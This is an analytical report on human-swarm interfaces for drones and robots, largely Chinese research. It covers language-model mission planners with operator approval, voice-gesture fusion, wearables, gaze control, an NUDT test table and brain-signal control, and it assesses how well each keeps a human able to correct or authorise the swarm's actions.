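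The software then assigns drones to the task, which can force a change to the operator's order. The swarm in the researchers' experiments had one drone with an ordinary camera for mapping, one with an infrared camera for finding survivors and one for relaying communications. If an operator gave that swarm the example order, only one of the two drones sent to the building could detect body heat. The software would have to either send the mapping drone as well, though it is poorly suited to the search, or disregard the number in the order and send only one drone.

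Finally, the model puts the subtasks in order and writes a Python program to fly the drones. Before the program runs, the operator receives a short summary of the plan and can open the model's reasoning and the code. The screen also shows live video, thermal images and the drones' settings. If the operator rejects the plan and gives a reason, the model treats the reason as a high-priority constraint and plans again. The drones move only after the operator explicitly confirms.

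This is a real approval step, and it comes before take-off, when a mistake is still easy to correct. However, the summary can hide an error. "Two drones will search the red-roofed building in area B" would repeat the operator's words and look correct even if the target field held the wrong building. The error would be visible in the code, but few rescue workers can check Python during an emergency. Highlighting the chosen building on the live image would make the error much easier to spot.

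### What the operator's review added

Ji and colleagues tested the framework in AirSim, a realistic drone simulator, with three experts, four operators of intermediate skill and three novices. Each person tried four methods at ten randomly generated disaster sites, for 400 trials in total. In every trial, three drones had to map the site, find survivors and maintain a communication link. The mission counted as a failure if a drone collided with something, left radio range or flew into a strong wind zone. In one method, the operators wrote the code themselves. In another, a language model wrote it without the knowledge base or worked examples. In the other two, the full framework planned the mission, either with the operator's review or without it.

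| | Operator writes code | Language model alone | Framework without review | Framework with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed | 87% | 11% | 62% | 94% |
| Survivors found | 93.1% | 68.5% | 79.8% | 94.8% |
| Average mission time | 1,295 s | 393 s | 387 s | 463 s |
| Workload score (0 to 100) | 71.2 | 68.5 | 42.8 | 28.3 |

The operator's review raised the success rate from 62% to 94% and added 76 seconds to the average mission. This is the best evidence in the Chinese work on language models that having a person check a plan can make a large difference. When operators flagged a problem, the system found a successful new plan in 97% of cases.

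Without review, 19 of every 100 missions ended in a wind zone, 12 lost communications because the relay drone was badly placed, and 7 failed because of routing errors among obstacles. The wind zones appeared at random places more than a minute into the mission, so the model could not have known about them when it planned. Ji and colleagues give the example of an operator who receives a weather alert and tells the system to avoid the northwest. That operator has information the model lacks, and feeding the alert directly to the model might have provided some of the benefit of review. The relay and routing failures are better evidence that human judgement helped, because they came from mistakes in the plan itself.

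Other results need some caution. The 64% saving in time is relative to people who wrote and debugged Python, so it doesn't show much about the advantage over a good map-based console. The researchers report a 42.9% fall in workload, but a drop from 71.2 to 28.3 is 42.9 points, or about 60%. Operators also reported less workload with the review than without it, although reviewing gave them more to do. This may be because failed missions frustrated them, since the questionnaire asks about frustration and performance as well as mental effort. Because the mission was always the same, the trials tested planning much more than the understanding of vague orders, and they never included an operator who said "that building" and meant a different one.

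An operator can approve a faulty plan, and 6% of the reviewed missions failed, so Ji and colleagues go too far in claiming that confirmation completely removes the risk of the model's errors during execution.

### What a preview can reveal

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system from Russia's Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology, with a co-author at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The operator writes one sentence, for example that some houses need checking because one may be on fire. A language model selects the places to inspect and marks them on an older aerial map for the operator to see. Ordinary software then divides the places among up to five drones.

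The simulated swarm found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. In five of the 11 failures, the model had placed no mark near the incident, and an operator could in principle have noticed the unmarked houses before take-off. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but its recognition software missed it, which no preview could have revealed. A map preview therefore helps with errors in the plan, but a person also needs to check what the drones report.

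Checking those reports can be a lot of work. A typical mission returned 37 images, and in a typical wildfire mission only 57% of the images showed the fire. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest ranking the images and grouping neighbouring ones. They used no human participants and leave open whether operators would catch the errors.

Sautenkov and colleagues also found a fault in an early prototype, in which the model wrote the code that sent out the drones. One model rescaled the coordinates without notice, which shifted every route. They then moved route planning and dispatch into fixed software that the model could call but not rewrite. Ji and colleagues' model still writes the flight program, so a similar error could go unnoticed even if the summary is accurate.

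### Orders every thirty seconds

In *Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models*, Zou, Ding and colleagues from Zhejiang University and an AVIC design institute in Chengdu put a language model in command of a simulated attacking force. The force had 320 small drones, eight aircraft to carry them, five fast aircraft and two early-warning planes. Its mission was to break through an enemy facility's defences and destroy the facility.

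Every 30 seconds the model received a text listing the position and condition of each unit and each detected enemy. It then output commands to move units to coordinates, attack a numbered target or release the small drones from their carriers. A person can add instructions in plain language, such as which targets to deal with first, and change them during the operation. These instructions are intent-level commands. The model selects the individual targets, and Zou and colleagues don't describe any step where a person approves them.

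Even when told only to "move", armed units here automatically deal with threats they meet on the way, and waiting units respond to nearby targets. An operator who saw only arrows on a map could approve a movement without realising that it permits attacks.

The researchers checked 300 replies and 5,000 commands from each model for errors, which suggests about 17 commands per reply. An operator approving every command would have less than two seconds for each, and one command can send a dozen drones at a target. Slowing the cycle would give the operator more time, but longer intervals led to lower scores in the researchers' tests. The pressure to leave the operator out comes from the design of the task and would remain even if the model made no errors.

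The models made errors. With GPT-3.5, an older model, 12.6% of commands had values outside the permitted range and 7.1% ordered a unit to do something it could not do. OpenAI's o1-mini had an error rate below 1.4% in every category. The software discards an unreadable reply and requests another, ignores commands with a wrong unit number, and moves coordinates outside the map to the nearest permitted value. This last correction keeps the simulation running, but it may send a drone somewhere that neither the operator nor the model specified.

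Checking a command's format does not reveal whether the command is a bad decision. DeepSeek-V3 followed the stated goal too literally, often ignoring nearby enemies and sending units straight at the main facility, with heavy losses. A classical algorithm that matches attackers to targets mathematically scored highest, at about 3,257 points, while the best language model reached about 3,109. The classical algorithm needed preset routes for the aircraft that do not attack, whereas the language model could command every type of unit and accept new priorities in plain words. On this evidence, language models do not fight better than the classical algorithm, and their main advantage is that people can talk to them.

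Other Chinese work makes bolder claims. The South China Morning Post reported on a language model from the Chengdu institute and Northwestern Polytechnical University that commands an electronic-warfare drone against enemy radar and communications. Test results suggested that the model made better decisions than experienced human experts. Developers who trust such a model more than an expert will tend to see human review as a delay. A Chinese patent application, *Unmanned plane cluster collaborative task planning method and system*, describes a swarm planner that retrieves relevant passages from a knowledge base on drone combat, much as Ji and colleagues' framework retrieves rescue tactics.

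### Free speech, fixed menu and a pause before firing

*Manned and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Cooperative Combat Framework Based on LLM* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Beihang University and an AVIC aircraft manufacturer in Chengdu, describes a system for a fighter pilot who commands several armed drones. The system keeps a person involved in the decision to fire. The pilot can phrase an order freely. A language model on board the drone compares the order with a library of prepared behaviours and returns the number of the best match, and the drone carries out that behaviour.

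This is a task menu that the operator reaches by speaking. Because the model can only return a number, it cannot invent a manoeuvre or write faulty flight code, which makes the swarm more predictable than one that runs a newly written program. The model can still choose the wrong behaviour, and when an order fits nothing in the library, the nearest match may be something the pilot did not intend. The model also determines when each part of a task is complete by comparing the drone's situation with conditions written in advance.

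At key points the drone reports back and waits for the pilot to confirm. It needs the pilot's authorisation before it releases a weapon, a rule Shi and colleagues included to reduce conflicts with ethics and law. The pilot makes this decision, the most important in an engagement, after approving the plan, and so can take new information into account. The drone signals changes through icons, text, flashing and colours so that a pilot who is busy flying will notice them.

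The value of the authorisation depends on what the pilot knows about the target. The simulated fights take place beyond visual range, where the pilot decides from radar data. The simulated radar reports each aircraft's model and whether it is friend or foe, so the pilot never faces an uncertain identification. The simulation also assumes that messages between aircraft within range arrive without delay or loss, so it cannot show what an armed drone would do if jamming blocked the pilot's answer.

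## Hand gestures and voice

Hand signals and short spoken phrases better suit a pilot in combat or a soldier on foot, who cannot always type into a console or explain a plan to a language model. Chinese engineers have tried both since at least 2018, when AVIC's Xi'an institute added them to a touch screen. Supporters call gestures natural and intuitive. But the known vocabularies consist almost entirely of steering commands, and researchers concluded from an early experiment in Beijing that a person in charge of several drones should work at a higher level than steering.

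### Beihang's case for the mission level

In *An Implementation of Non-electronic Human-Swarm Interface for Multi-agent System in Cooperative Searching* (2019), Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported an experiment at Beihang University in which one operator controlled four or more drones at the same time during a search. They concluded that, because human cognition is limited, a person should influence the group at a higher level, such as the mission. They also built a prototype of the interface, tried it in practice and reported the problems they met.

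Their abstract calls the interface "non-electronic" without defining the word. It most likely describes the operator's end, where a person might use hand signals or speech instead of a joystick or keyboard. It cannot describe the whole system, since orders still have to reach the drones, normally by radio. The abstract doesn't report an error rate or the number of operators or flights. The stated purpose was to combine a pilot's abilities with a group of drones in "Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Buzzer Tactics". "Buzzer" is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese word for a swarm of bees, so the researchers may well have had combat in mind.

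Cognitive limits restrict how many drones an operator can correct one by one. In AVIC's simulation, an operator with four drones took 3 seconds per reaction, so correcting each drone in turn would take 12 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 180 metres in that time. At that rate, one round of corrections for 200 drones would take ten minutes. An order such as "search this field" takes no longer to give to 200 drones than to four, because software works out the routes.

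This arithmetic supports moving the operator to a higher level of control, but a single prototype is weak evidence that the mission is the right level. A stronger test would have the same operators search the same ground twice, once steering every drone and once giving only mission orders, and compare what they found and missed. The abstract presents the point as verified but mentions no such comparison. DARPA's OFFSET exercise, in which a commander chose plays for a hundred vehicles, is better evidence that mission-level control works.

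Cognitive limits are a good reason to relieve the operator of steering, but they don't show that the operator should also give up the choice of target. An operator can order a search and still judge what the drones find, as in Northwestern Polytechnical University's group chat.

### Fusing voice with gesture

In *Multimodal Fusion of Voice and Gesture Data for UAV Control* (2022), Xiang, Tan and colleagues combined speech with hand movements to try to make short commands more reliable. The first author, Xiaojia Xiang, is very probably the Xiang Xiaojia of NUDT whom NDTV quoted on the 200-drone test in 2026, since the name and field both match. If so, the military university behind that test was working on gestures at least four years earlier.

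The operator wears a helmet and explores a simulated city. A microphone picks up speech, and a small optical sensor called a Leap Motion controller tracks the hands. An order has up to three parts: an object, an action and an amount.

To select the object, the operator extends the index and middle fingers for the drones, or the thumb and index finger for the scene. Bending the thumb and index finger while extending the other three selects the viewpoint. To give the action, the operator moves an open hand forward, backward, left, right, up or down, or rotates it to turn the drone. Moving both hands apart or together zooms the scene. The operator sets the amount by how far the hand turns, which the software reads as 30, 45 or 60 degrees, or by the gap between the fingertips. A small gap means ten and a large one means a thousand, so misreading the gap could change an order a hundredfold.

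The spoken version follows the same pattern, as in "UAV, move left, large scale". The speaker can put a number before "UAV" to address one particular drone.

Each channel has its own recognition software, and another program combines the two results. Xiang and colleagues change the weight of each channel while the system runs. A simple weighted sum with invented numbers shows how this can help. Suppose the operator says "right" and moves a hand to the right, but a passing truck drowns out the word. The speech software scores "left" at 0.8 and "right" at 0.2, while the gesture software scores "left" at 0.3 and "right" at 0.7. With equal weights, "left" wins by 0.55 to 0.45. If the program detects the noise and changes the weights to 0.3 for speech and 0.7 for gesture, "right" wins by the same margin. The program has to identify the unreliable channel, which is difficult when a recogniser gives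 a wrong answer a high score.

### What the 95.88% measures

In the researchers' test, the software correctly recognized 76.95% of orders given by gesture alone, 83.83% of those given by speech alone, and 95.88% of those that combined the two.

A gain of that size is plausible. If the two channels made mistakes independently, both would misread the same command 3.7% of the time, so a program that always picked the correct channel when there was one would reach 96.3% accuracy. The reported figure is so close to this that either the weighting must have worked very well or the conditions must have been easy. If these accuracies held for a choice among the six directions, the formula for information per selection would give about 1.3 bits per command with gestures alone and 2.2 with both channels.

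The accuracy test distinguished three kinds of error: the software could miss a command, replace it with another, or add one that the operator never gave. A single accuracy figure does not separate these errors, although their effects differ. The operator loses a few seconds repeating a missed command, whereas an added command makes a drone move without instruction.

Ten volunteers then used the system on a simulated exploration flight. They gave 811 direction commands, of which 18 went wrong, an error rate of 2.2%, or almost two errors per volunteer. This was a lower error rate than in the accuracy test. The volunteers gave the "forward" command 325 times but "backward" only three times, so the flight hardly tested whether the software can recognise "backward". In a questionnaire, they gave the system an average of 6.8 for being intuitive and easy to learn, and the most common mark was 7.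 The questionnaire describes the task as operating "a UAV", so the volunteers probably flew one drone, although the grammar allows for several.

Nobody in the study flew the same route with a joystick, which one of the journal's two anonymous reviewers pointed out in the published review record. This reviewer asked for the system's delay and for its error rate compared with a joystick's, and wondered whether so few researchers publish on voice and gesture control of drones because it performs worse. After the revision, the reviewer still considered most of the comments unanswered. The other reviewer, who had asked for tests in a real environment, accepted the revised paper.

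The missing comparison matters because combining input channels helps most when each one is weak. In AVIC's simulation with four drones, adding gestures and speech to the touch screen barely improved accuracy. Xiang and colleagues showed that speech and gesture work better together than apart, but not that an operator with a hand free for a joystick should use either.

### Gloves, skin sensors and phones

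Later Chinese work used sensors worn on the operator's body instead of cameras. A review by You, Han and colleagues, from the North University of China and a unit of the People's Liberation Army, covers sensors that detect the electrical activity of muscles, the stretching of a material over a joint, the motion of the hand, or ultrasound and light signals. The applications they discuss are avoiding obstacles, planning a path and following a trajectory, all of which concern how a drone flies.

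Engineers at China's Northeastern University built a touchpad that feels like a sticking plaster. The Star's *Drone control with the swipe of a finger?* (2024) describes a soft rubber base under liquid-metal electrodes and nine touch-sensing arrays made of hydrogel, a soft, water-rich material. The wearer swipes a pattern across the pad. According to OODA Loop's brief of the same title, a Bluetooth transmitter sends the signal to a control platform, which passes the command to a drone. If each array registers separately, swipes from one array to another give 72 possible signals, so the wearer's memory would limit the number of usable commands well before the sensor did.

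Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Healing Hydrogel-Based Triboelectric Nanogenerator in Smart Glove System for Integrated Drone Safety*, made a glove that recognises both its wearer and the wearer's gestures. It uses the triboelectric effect, in which materials become charged when they touch and separate. The team argues that earlier smart gloves are too insecure for high-risk settings. A glove that works only for its owner would stop an enemy who picked it up from flying the drone. Verifying who gives the orders is part of controlling a weapon, but it does not improve the orders themselves. At the Beijing Institute of Technology, Shin, Zheng and colleagues, in *Coordinated hierarchical ion-electron hydrogel for flexible sensing and drone gesture control*, also pair a hydrogel sensor with a neural network that recognises gestures.

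These wearables are advances in materials and sensing, and none of their developers claims to control a swarm with them. The 2025 Chinese system that does involve several drones uses ordinary phones or tablets. *Integrated UAV Swarm and Human-Machine Interaction Platform for Real-Time Mobile Training* (Hu, 2025) describes a teaching simulator from the Changjiang Water Resources Committee in Wuhan. Students use gestures and voice commands to practise formation control and obstacle avoidance with a simulated swarm, and the platform scores their performance. Hu aims to avoid the cost and risk of training with real aircraft. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) cites both Hu's platform and the 2022 fusion study, so researchers are still pursuing this line of work.

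### Commands that a hand can express

Sorting the vocabularies by what they determine gives a lopsided result.

| System | Commands | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Influence on the mission; no list of individual commands | Intent-level, by the researchers' description |
| Xiang and colleagues, 2022 | Move in six directions, turn, change the view, set an amount | Steering, plus changes to the display |
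| Northeastern University touchpad, 2024 | Swipe patterns for one drone | Probably steering |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Gestures that control a drone's motion | Steering |
| Hu, 2025 | Formation control and obstacle avoidance | Steering |

No system in the table is known to have a command for naming, approving or rejecting a target. The pattern also holds outside China. *Fluidic Body* (2026), which reviews methods for operating swarms before proposing a new one, finds that operators mostly specify geometry, such as a place to reach or a shape to hold.

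Gestures suit spatial commands, because a new user can guess that moving a hand left means the drone should move left. No hand movement looks like "search for survivors" or "ignore the second truck", so a designer has to invent a sign and the operator has to memorise it. Xiang and colleagues already needed such signs, since two extended fingers don't resemble a drone. Gestures are therefore most intuitive for steering, which is the work that Zhang and colleagues wanted to take away from the operator.

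*Fluidic Body* offers a partial way around this. The operator's hand movements change the properties of an imaginary fluid, and the robots respond by flowing around obstacles or pushing objects. The method should be quick to learn because people know from everyday life how materials move and deform. It widens the range of behaviour a hand can control, but it still works on the group as a whole, and the operator cannot single out a target.

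Speech has no such limit, because a speaker can refer to anything that has a name, but the software must understand what is said. Xiang and colleagues' fixed grammar makes recognition easier by excluding almost everything a person might want to say. Later systems use language models that accept free sentences, so orders can again be vague.

A designer can also build longer orders from a few gestures, but errors then accumulate. If the software recognises each part 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it recognises a whole three-part order correctly about 86% of the time. Adding more gestures avoids long sequences, but gestures become harder for both the software and the operator to tell apart as their number grows.

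### Outside the laboratory

An optical sensor works only while the operator's hands stay within its view. Sensors that rely on ordinary light fail in the dark. Infrared trackers supply their own light and work better at night, but strong sunlight can interfere with them. Thick gloves especially interfere with signs that depend on which fingers the operator extends. The zoom gesture needs both hands, so an operator holding a rifle or a ladder cannot use it.

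The operator also has to know what "left" means. In a helmet that shows the drone's own view, the operator's left is the drone's left, but when a drone faces someone watching from the ground, the two are opposite. Drones in a swarm can face different directions, so "left" has to refer to the map or to the group's direction of travel, and the display needs to show which.

Wearable sensors need no camera and can work in the dark. In *AI-powered wearable turns gestures into robot commands*, Labios (2025) explains that they work well while the user sits still, but their signals break down when the user moves. Engineers at the University of California San Diego combined stretchable electronics with AI to address this, and report that their system works while the wearer runs, rides in a car or floats on rough water. Operators would need comparable results from the Chinese gloves and touchpads before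 relying on them in a vehicle.

People move their hands faster and more smoothly under the stress of a severe emergency than in a calm setting, so gesture-recognition software trained on relaxed volunteers may do worse when an order is urgent.

Voice commands work in the dark and when the operator's hands are full, but wind, engines and gunfire can drown them out, and soldiers who are hiding may not want to talk. Hu's platform recognises speech with a model in the cloud, which is sensible for a classroom, but an operator in the field would lose voice commands whenever the network failed.

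Combining speech and gestures helps the operator when one fails and the other still works, as in a loud workshop with good lighting. On a battlefield at night, noise can interfere with speech while darkness and gloves interfere with gestures. The two channels would then fail together rather than independently, and 95.88% would look less attainable. The simulated flights did not test this.

### If one of the commands were "attack"

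A designer could easily add a target-level command to the 2022 system by giving its grammar a new object, such as "target three", and a new action. The program that combines the channels would be a greater concern, because it lets one channel override the other. This helps when the operator gives a left-turn command in a noisy place, but it could also let a misheard word trigger an attack while the operator's hand was signalling something else.

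For weapon commands, the designer could require speech and gesture to agree. With the accuracies from the 2022 test, and assuming six possible commands, independent errors and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong commands, both would be right in about 64.5% of attempts and would agree on the same wrong command in about 0.7%. In the remaining 35% or so they would disagree, and the operator would have to repeat the order. Few people would accept so many repetitions while steering, but the delay might be acceptable for a decision to use force, provided the target did not have to be hit within seconds.

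When the operator's voice and gesture commands match, they show what the operator meant to order. The operator still needs the display to check that target three is the right vehicle, but these studies treat the display mainly as a way to show where the drone is going.

The operator would also need a way to cancel the order. Xiang and colleagues' gesture table has signs for moving, turning and zooming, but none for stop, cancel or confirm. The omission does little harm when an order only moves a drone by a set amount, but an operator who had ordered an attack would have no gesture for calling it off.

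## Gaze control and the NUDT test platform

Gaze can single out one object among many, which the gesture vocabularies could not do. An operator can pick out the third truck in a column by looking at it, without needing a sign or a name for it. Chinese researchers have used eye trackers to direct groups of ground robots, though mostly to tell the robots where to go. Gaze control is difficult because people also look at many things they don't want to choose.

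### From the pupil to a motion command

Most eye trackers work without touching the eye. As Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Survey of Research Progress in Visual Interaction Technology Based on Eye Movement Information*, infrared light makes a small reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and a camera records both the reflection and the pupil. When the eye turns, the pupil moves relative to the reflection. The user first looks at a few known points on the screen so that the software can match eye positions to those points. The software can then estimate the gaze point, the spot the user is looking at.

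*Human-Swarm Robots Interaction Approach Based on Virtual Reality and Eye Tracking* (Xu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses gaze to control a swarm. The team came from Xi'an University of Architecture and Technology and Northwestern Polytechnical University, where other researchers had built the drone group chat. They wanted to replace manual remote control, which they considered a poor fit for swarms. The operator views the swarm in a virtual reality (VR) scene. Software extracts the pupil's coordinates and the gaze point from the eye-tracking data and converts them into motion commands.

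The study's abstract does not give the conversion rule, but the two measurements suit different commands. Pupil position can work like a joystick, controlling the swarm's direction and speed. For example, if the software scored the pupil from −1 at the far left to 1 at the far right and multiplied the score by a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, a score of 0.4 would move the swarm right at 0.2 metres per second. A neutral zone around the centre would keep tiny eye movements from moving the robots. The gaze point can specify a destination. Software can extend the line of sight to the ground in the virtual scene, convert that spot into coordinates in the real room and send the robots there. A series of gaze points makes a path.

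Xu and colleagues ran three experiments with real robots: roaming, target tracking and trajectory following. Judging by their names, the tasks appear to involve steering the group freely, towards a goal and along a path. "Target" does not necessarily mean something to attack, since the Chinese word also means "goal" and the English abstract calls the task "goal-oriented tracking".

The team reports that the method allowed flexible and convenient remote control. The abstract doesn't give the number of robots or an error rate, and it doesn't compare the method with the manual control that the team criticises. The experiments are evidence that eye movements can control a real swarm, but not that they work better than a joystick.

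A VR scene has the advantage of showing a scattered group in one view, but a computer-drawn truck is no better than a map symbol for checking a target.

### Looking without choosing

Researchers call accidental selection by gaze the "Midas touch" problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold. *Research status and prospects of key technologies of eye-based interaction*, a 2024 review from the Beijing Institute of Technology, lists it as a key problem, along with low spatial accuracy and visual fatigue. Low accuracy makes accidental selection worse. At 60 centimetres from the screen, a one-degree error moves the gaze point by about a centimetre. On a map where one centimetre represents 100 metres, the software could confuse a truck with a house 100 metres away.

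The simplest remedy is a dwell time, where the software selects an object only after the operator has looked at it for a set period, such as one second. This filters out passing glances, but people also look for a long time at things that puzzle them. If an operator stared at a truck because it might be an ambulance, the software would treat the truck as selected.

A deliberate blink can serve as a click. Hu, Tong and colleagues describe a system that lets people with disabilities control a mouse by recognising deliberate blinks from how far and for how long the eye closes. They warn that involuntary blinks can disrupt commands and that long use tires the eyes.

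Another solution is selection by smooth pursuit, the steady eye movement with which a person follows a moving object. *VRpursuits* (Khamis, Oechsner and colleagues, 2018) studied this in VR. The software compares the path of the eye with the paths of the objects on display and selects the one that matches. This works well with static scenery, since the eye rarely makes such a movement by chance. On a swarm display, though, the drones and vehicles are already moving, so an operator who is only watching a truck would follow it with the same eye movement and might select it by accident. A designer could give each truck a small circling marker that the operator has to follow to select the truck.

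Xu and colleagues do not mention a dwell time, a blink or any other confirmation in their abstract. Their roaming task may not need one, because a stray glance moves the robots only slightly and the next glance can correct it. But an operator who steers with the eyes risks a turn whenever they inspect the rear of the formation. In target tracking, a stray glance could replace the goal.

Other Chinese designs limit the damage from stray glances by using gaze to control less. *Shared Control of Multi-Robot Formations* describes a system in which the operator moves a formation with a force-feedback hand controller and uses gaze only to switch its shape. The robots hold the formation and avoid obstacles by themselves. A stray glance might change a line into a wedge, but it would not redirect the group. The researchers measured a 17.42% gain in control efficiency over the hand controller alone.

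In *Human-robot team interaction system based on eye tracking and haptic feedback*, Zhai, Zeng and colleagues (2024) at Southeast University in Nanjing addressed the operator's need to use their eyes both to give commands and to check on the robots. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset, which places virtual controls over the real surroundings, and gives commands by gaze. The system uses vibration and squeezing to indicate how the formation's size is changing and whether the robots have completed the formation, so the operator has less need to look away from the controls. It carried out 93.3% of commands successfully. A failure rate of about one in fifteen is tolerable for a formation change, which the operator can repeat, but not for an order to attack.

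Fang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Movement-Based Human-Swarm Interaction for Coverage Control of Mobile Robots With Constraints*, made gaze an influence on the robots instead of a switch. Their robots spread out to watch an area, and the operator's gaze raises the importance of whatever lies near it. The researchers use a Gaussian function, a bell-shaped curve whose simplest form gives a place at distance d from the gaze point the weight

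w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the width of the curve. If σ is 2 metres, a place 2 metres from the gaze point gets 61% of the maximum weight, and one 6 metres away gets about 1%. The software divides the area among the robots and moves them to cover the heavily weighted places better. The controller also allows for walls that block the view, a limited sensing range and places that need more than one robot. The team tested it with several small wheeled robots and a HoloLens 2, an augmented-reality headset.

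A brief glance does little harm here, because the robots shift gradually and spread out again when the operator looks elsewhere. But they gather where the operator is already looking, and in a search they may be more useful in the areas the operator is neglecting.

A patent application from the Beijing Institute of Technology, *Unmanned aerial vehicle control method based on natural language and eye movement* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), adds speech to gaze control. It claims a method in which a language model combines what the user says with where the user is looking to work out a destination for one drone. If the user says "go to that building", the gaze can show which building is meant. This could help with the two red-roofed buildings that might confuse Ji and colleagues' planner. Because the method needs an instruction as well as a gaze, looking around in silence should not move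 the drone. However, the claims include no step in which the user confirms the inferred destination before the system generates a flight path.

### Robots on a table of screens

In *DVRP-MHSI* (2024), Zhu, Zeng and colleagues describe a test platform at NUDT, the military university behind the 200-drone test. The platform accepts several kinds of input, so researchers can try different interfaces on the same robots.

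Small three-wheeled robots with 3D-printed bodies drive on top of four large touchscreens that form a single surface. The screens can display a burning forest or a disaster site beneath the robots. The screens also read a code on the underside of each robot and measure its position, speed and direction, with an average position error of millimetres, so the robots need no sensors to locate themselves. One computer runs the robots and the simulated surroundings, and a second processes the operator's signals.

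Zhu and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of input. In the first demonstration, a participant wore a 64-electrode EEG cap and looked at one of 40 flickering areas in an overhead image of the test field. Software recognised the choice, area 26, and decided how the robots would get there. Several robots then gathered in that area, one leading and the others following.

In the second, a wristband measured the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. A small neural network, calibrated for each person, recognised five gestures: stop, up, down, left and right. The gestures that Xiang and colleagues published in 2022 did not include "stop". One participant moved ten robots at once, all with the same command. To avoid false commands, the software waited for each gesture to stabilise, which added about half a second. This delay hardly matters for robots on a table, but a drone flying at 15 metres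 a second would travel about 7.5 metres before the command was sent.

To test gaze control, the researchers placed a commercial eye tracker beneath a screen, with the participant 45 to 95 centimetres away. A robot first drove continually to wherever the participant looked, visiting the four corners of the field in turn. Because the system treated every look as a command, it was fully subject to the Midas touch problem.

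The participant then drew a path by eye. When the recording ended, the software fitted a smooth curve to the gaze points, and three robots followed the curve in formation after a command to move. This handles accidental looks much better because, although a stray glance can still bend the curve, the operator can see and redraw it before the robots move.

Zhu and colleagues give no success rates for these demonstrations and acknowledge that the range of scenarios was narrow. They regard the platform as their main contribution, which is fair because the demonstrations show that the devices can drive the robots but measure little about the people using them.

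### Why the researchers keep a human

Zhu and colleagues expect swarms to operate autonomously most of the time, but they give four reasons for keeping a human operator. A person can correct the swarm's mistaken decisions, contribute intuition or information that the swarm lacks, "take responsibility for critical decisions" in high-risk tasks, and change the swarm's instructions when the mission's goals change.

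None of the demonstrations tests whether a person can take that responsibility. The tasks were not high-risk, and the robots never proposed an action for the participant to accept or refuse or made deliberate mistakes for the participant to catch. Participants also held no information that changed the right answer. Leading a robot from corner to corner by gaze comes closest to any of the four roles, because the participant kept changing the destination, but no mission goal prompted the changes.

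Researchers could use the platform to test whether operators catch a swarm's targeting mistakes. The screens might show a military launcher and a fire engine while the swarm recommends attacking one of them, and in some trials the recommendation would be wrong. Researchers could then measure how often operators reject the wrong vehicle, how long they take and what they look at first. The eye tracker would be especially useful because it could show when an operator approved a target without looking at it. That operator may take the blame for the attack without having made much of a decision.

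*HI-GVF* (2025), a follow-up from the same NUDT team, gives the operator more to decide. In a firefighting task, the operator draws a path by gaze, selects a robot through EEG and pauses it with a hand gesture. The operator can also change which fire the robots deal with first. The title refers to a guiding vector field, which assigns every point on the ground an arrow that leads a robot onto a path and then along it. For example, the field for a path running east might combine an eastward speed of 1 metre per second with a pull towards the path of 0.5 metres per second for every metre of distance. A robot two metres north of the path would head south-east, then turn gradually east as it approached.

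The researchers combine the human's intention with the robots' own and spread the result through the group. A separate safety calculation adjusts the robots' speeds to prevent collisions, so a robot may leave the operator's path to avoid another. In simulations and experiments, the researchers found that the method improved task performance.

Changing the order of the fires tests shifting goals better than driving round four corners does, and it gives the operator some influence over individual targets. But setting priorities gives the operator less control than refusing targets would. Firefighting robots should reach every fire eventually, but moving a doubtful vehicle to the bottom of an attack list would only delay the attack on it.

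### What the central computer hides

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes a robotic swarm as needing no central controller, but on the NUDT table a central computer tracks every robot's position. Zhu and colleagues call this "simulated decentralized" because researchers can choose how much of the central information each robot receives. They prefer it partly because it is hard to attach a human interface to a truly decentralised platform, where each robot is limited to its own sensing and communication. They thus removed one of the main difficulties of directing a real swarm so that they could study the interface.

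An operator at the table can check on a robot by looking at it, but drones in the field have to estimate their own positions and report them by radio. If a drone flies at 15 metres a second and reports every two seconds, its symbol on the map can be 30 metres behind the drone even if the reported position was correct. Jamming can make both the estimate and the delay much worse. When a symbol stops moving, the operator may not know whether the drone has crashed, lost its link or continued towards its target.

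Orders are also less certain to arrive. If a "stop" reaches only eight of ten drones, the other two carry on with the old order and the group splits. *HI-GVF* gives this problem more weight and, citing limited bandwidth and interference, has the operator directly influence only one robot. The influence then spreads through the group, which takes time. If ten drones pass on an order in a chain and each step takes 0.2 seconds, the last drone receives it 1.8 seconds after the first, having flown another 27 metres at 15 metres a second.

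A wheeled robot that receives the command "stop" stands still, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its designers must decide whether "stop" should make it circle, climb away or fly home.

Researchers could reproduce some of these conditions on the table by having the central computer delay position reports, add errors to them or withhold a few robots' orders. They could then compare the operator's picture of the swarm with the robots' true positions, measured to the millimetre, which is nearly impossible outdoors. No such trial appears in the published demonstrations.

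## Steering drones with brain signals

At NUDT's touchscreen table, EEG showed which area a participant was looking at, and software drove the robots there. Other Chinese researchers have used brain signals to direct drones in much the same way. A computer turns the operator's signal into one of a few commands, and an autopilot flies the drones. The operator's control therefore depends on which commands are available and what the software adds to each one.

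*A survey of brain-computer interface-based unmanned aerial vehicle control systems* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing systems into those that use one kind of signal and hybrids that combine several. Its corresponding author, Xiang Xiaojia of NUDT, has the same name and employer as the researcher who explained the 200-drone test on television.

### BIT's reconnaissance drone

A team led from the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT) built a brain-controlled drone for scouting a battlefield from a distance and presented it in the journal of the China Ordnance Society (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Remote Brain-controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle System Based on Brain-machine Interface*). Much of the same team also wrote an English paper about a remote brain-controlled drone, *Remote-Oriented Brain-Controlled Unmanned Aerial Vehicle for IoT* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2024).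 That paper proposes search and rescue, traffic monitoring and power line inspection as uses, and its abstract does not mention the battlefield.

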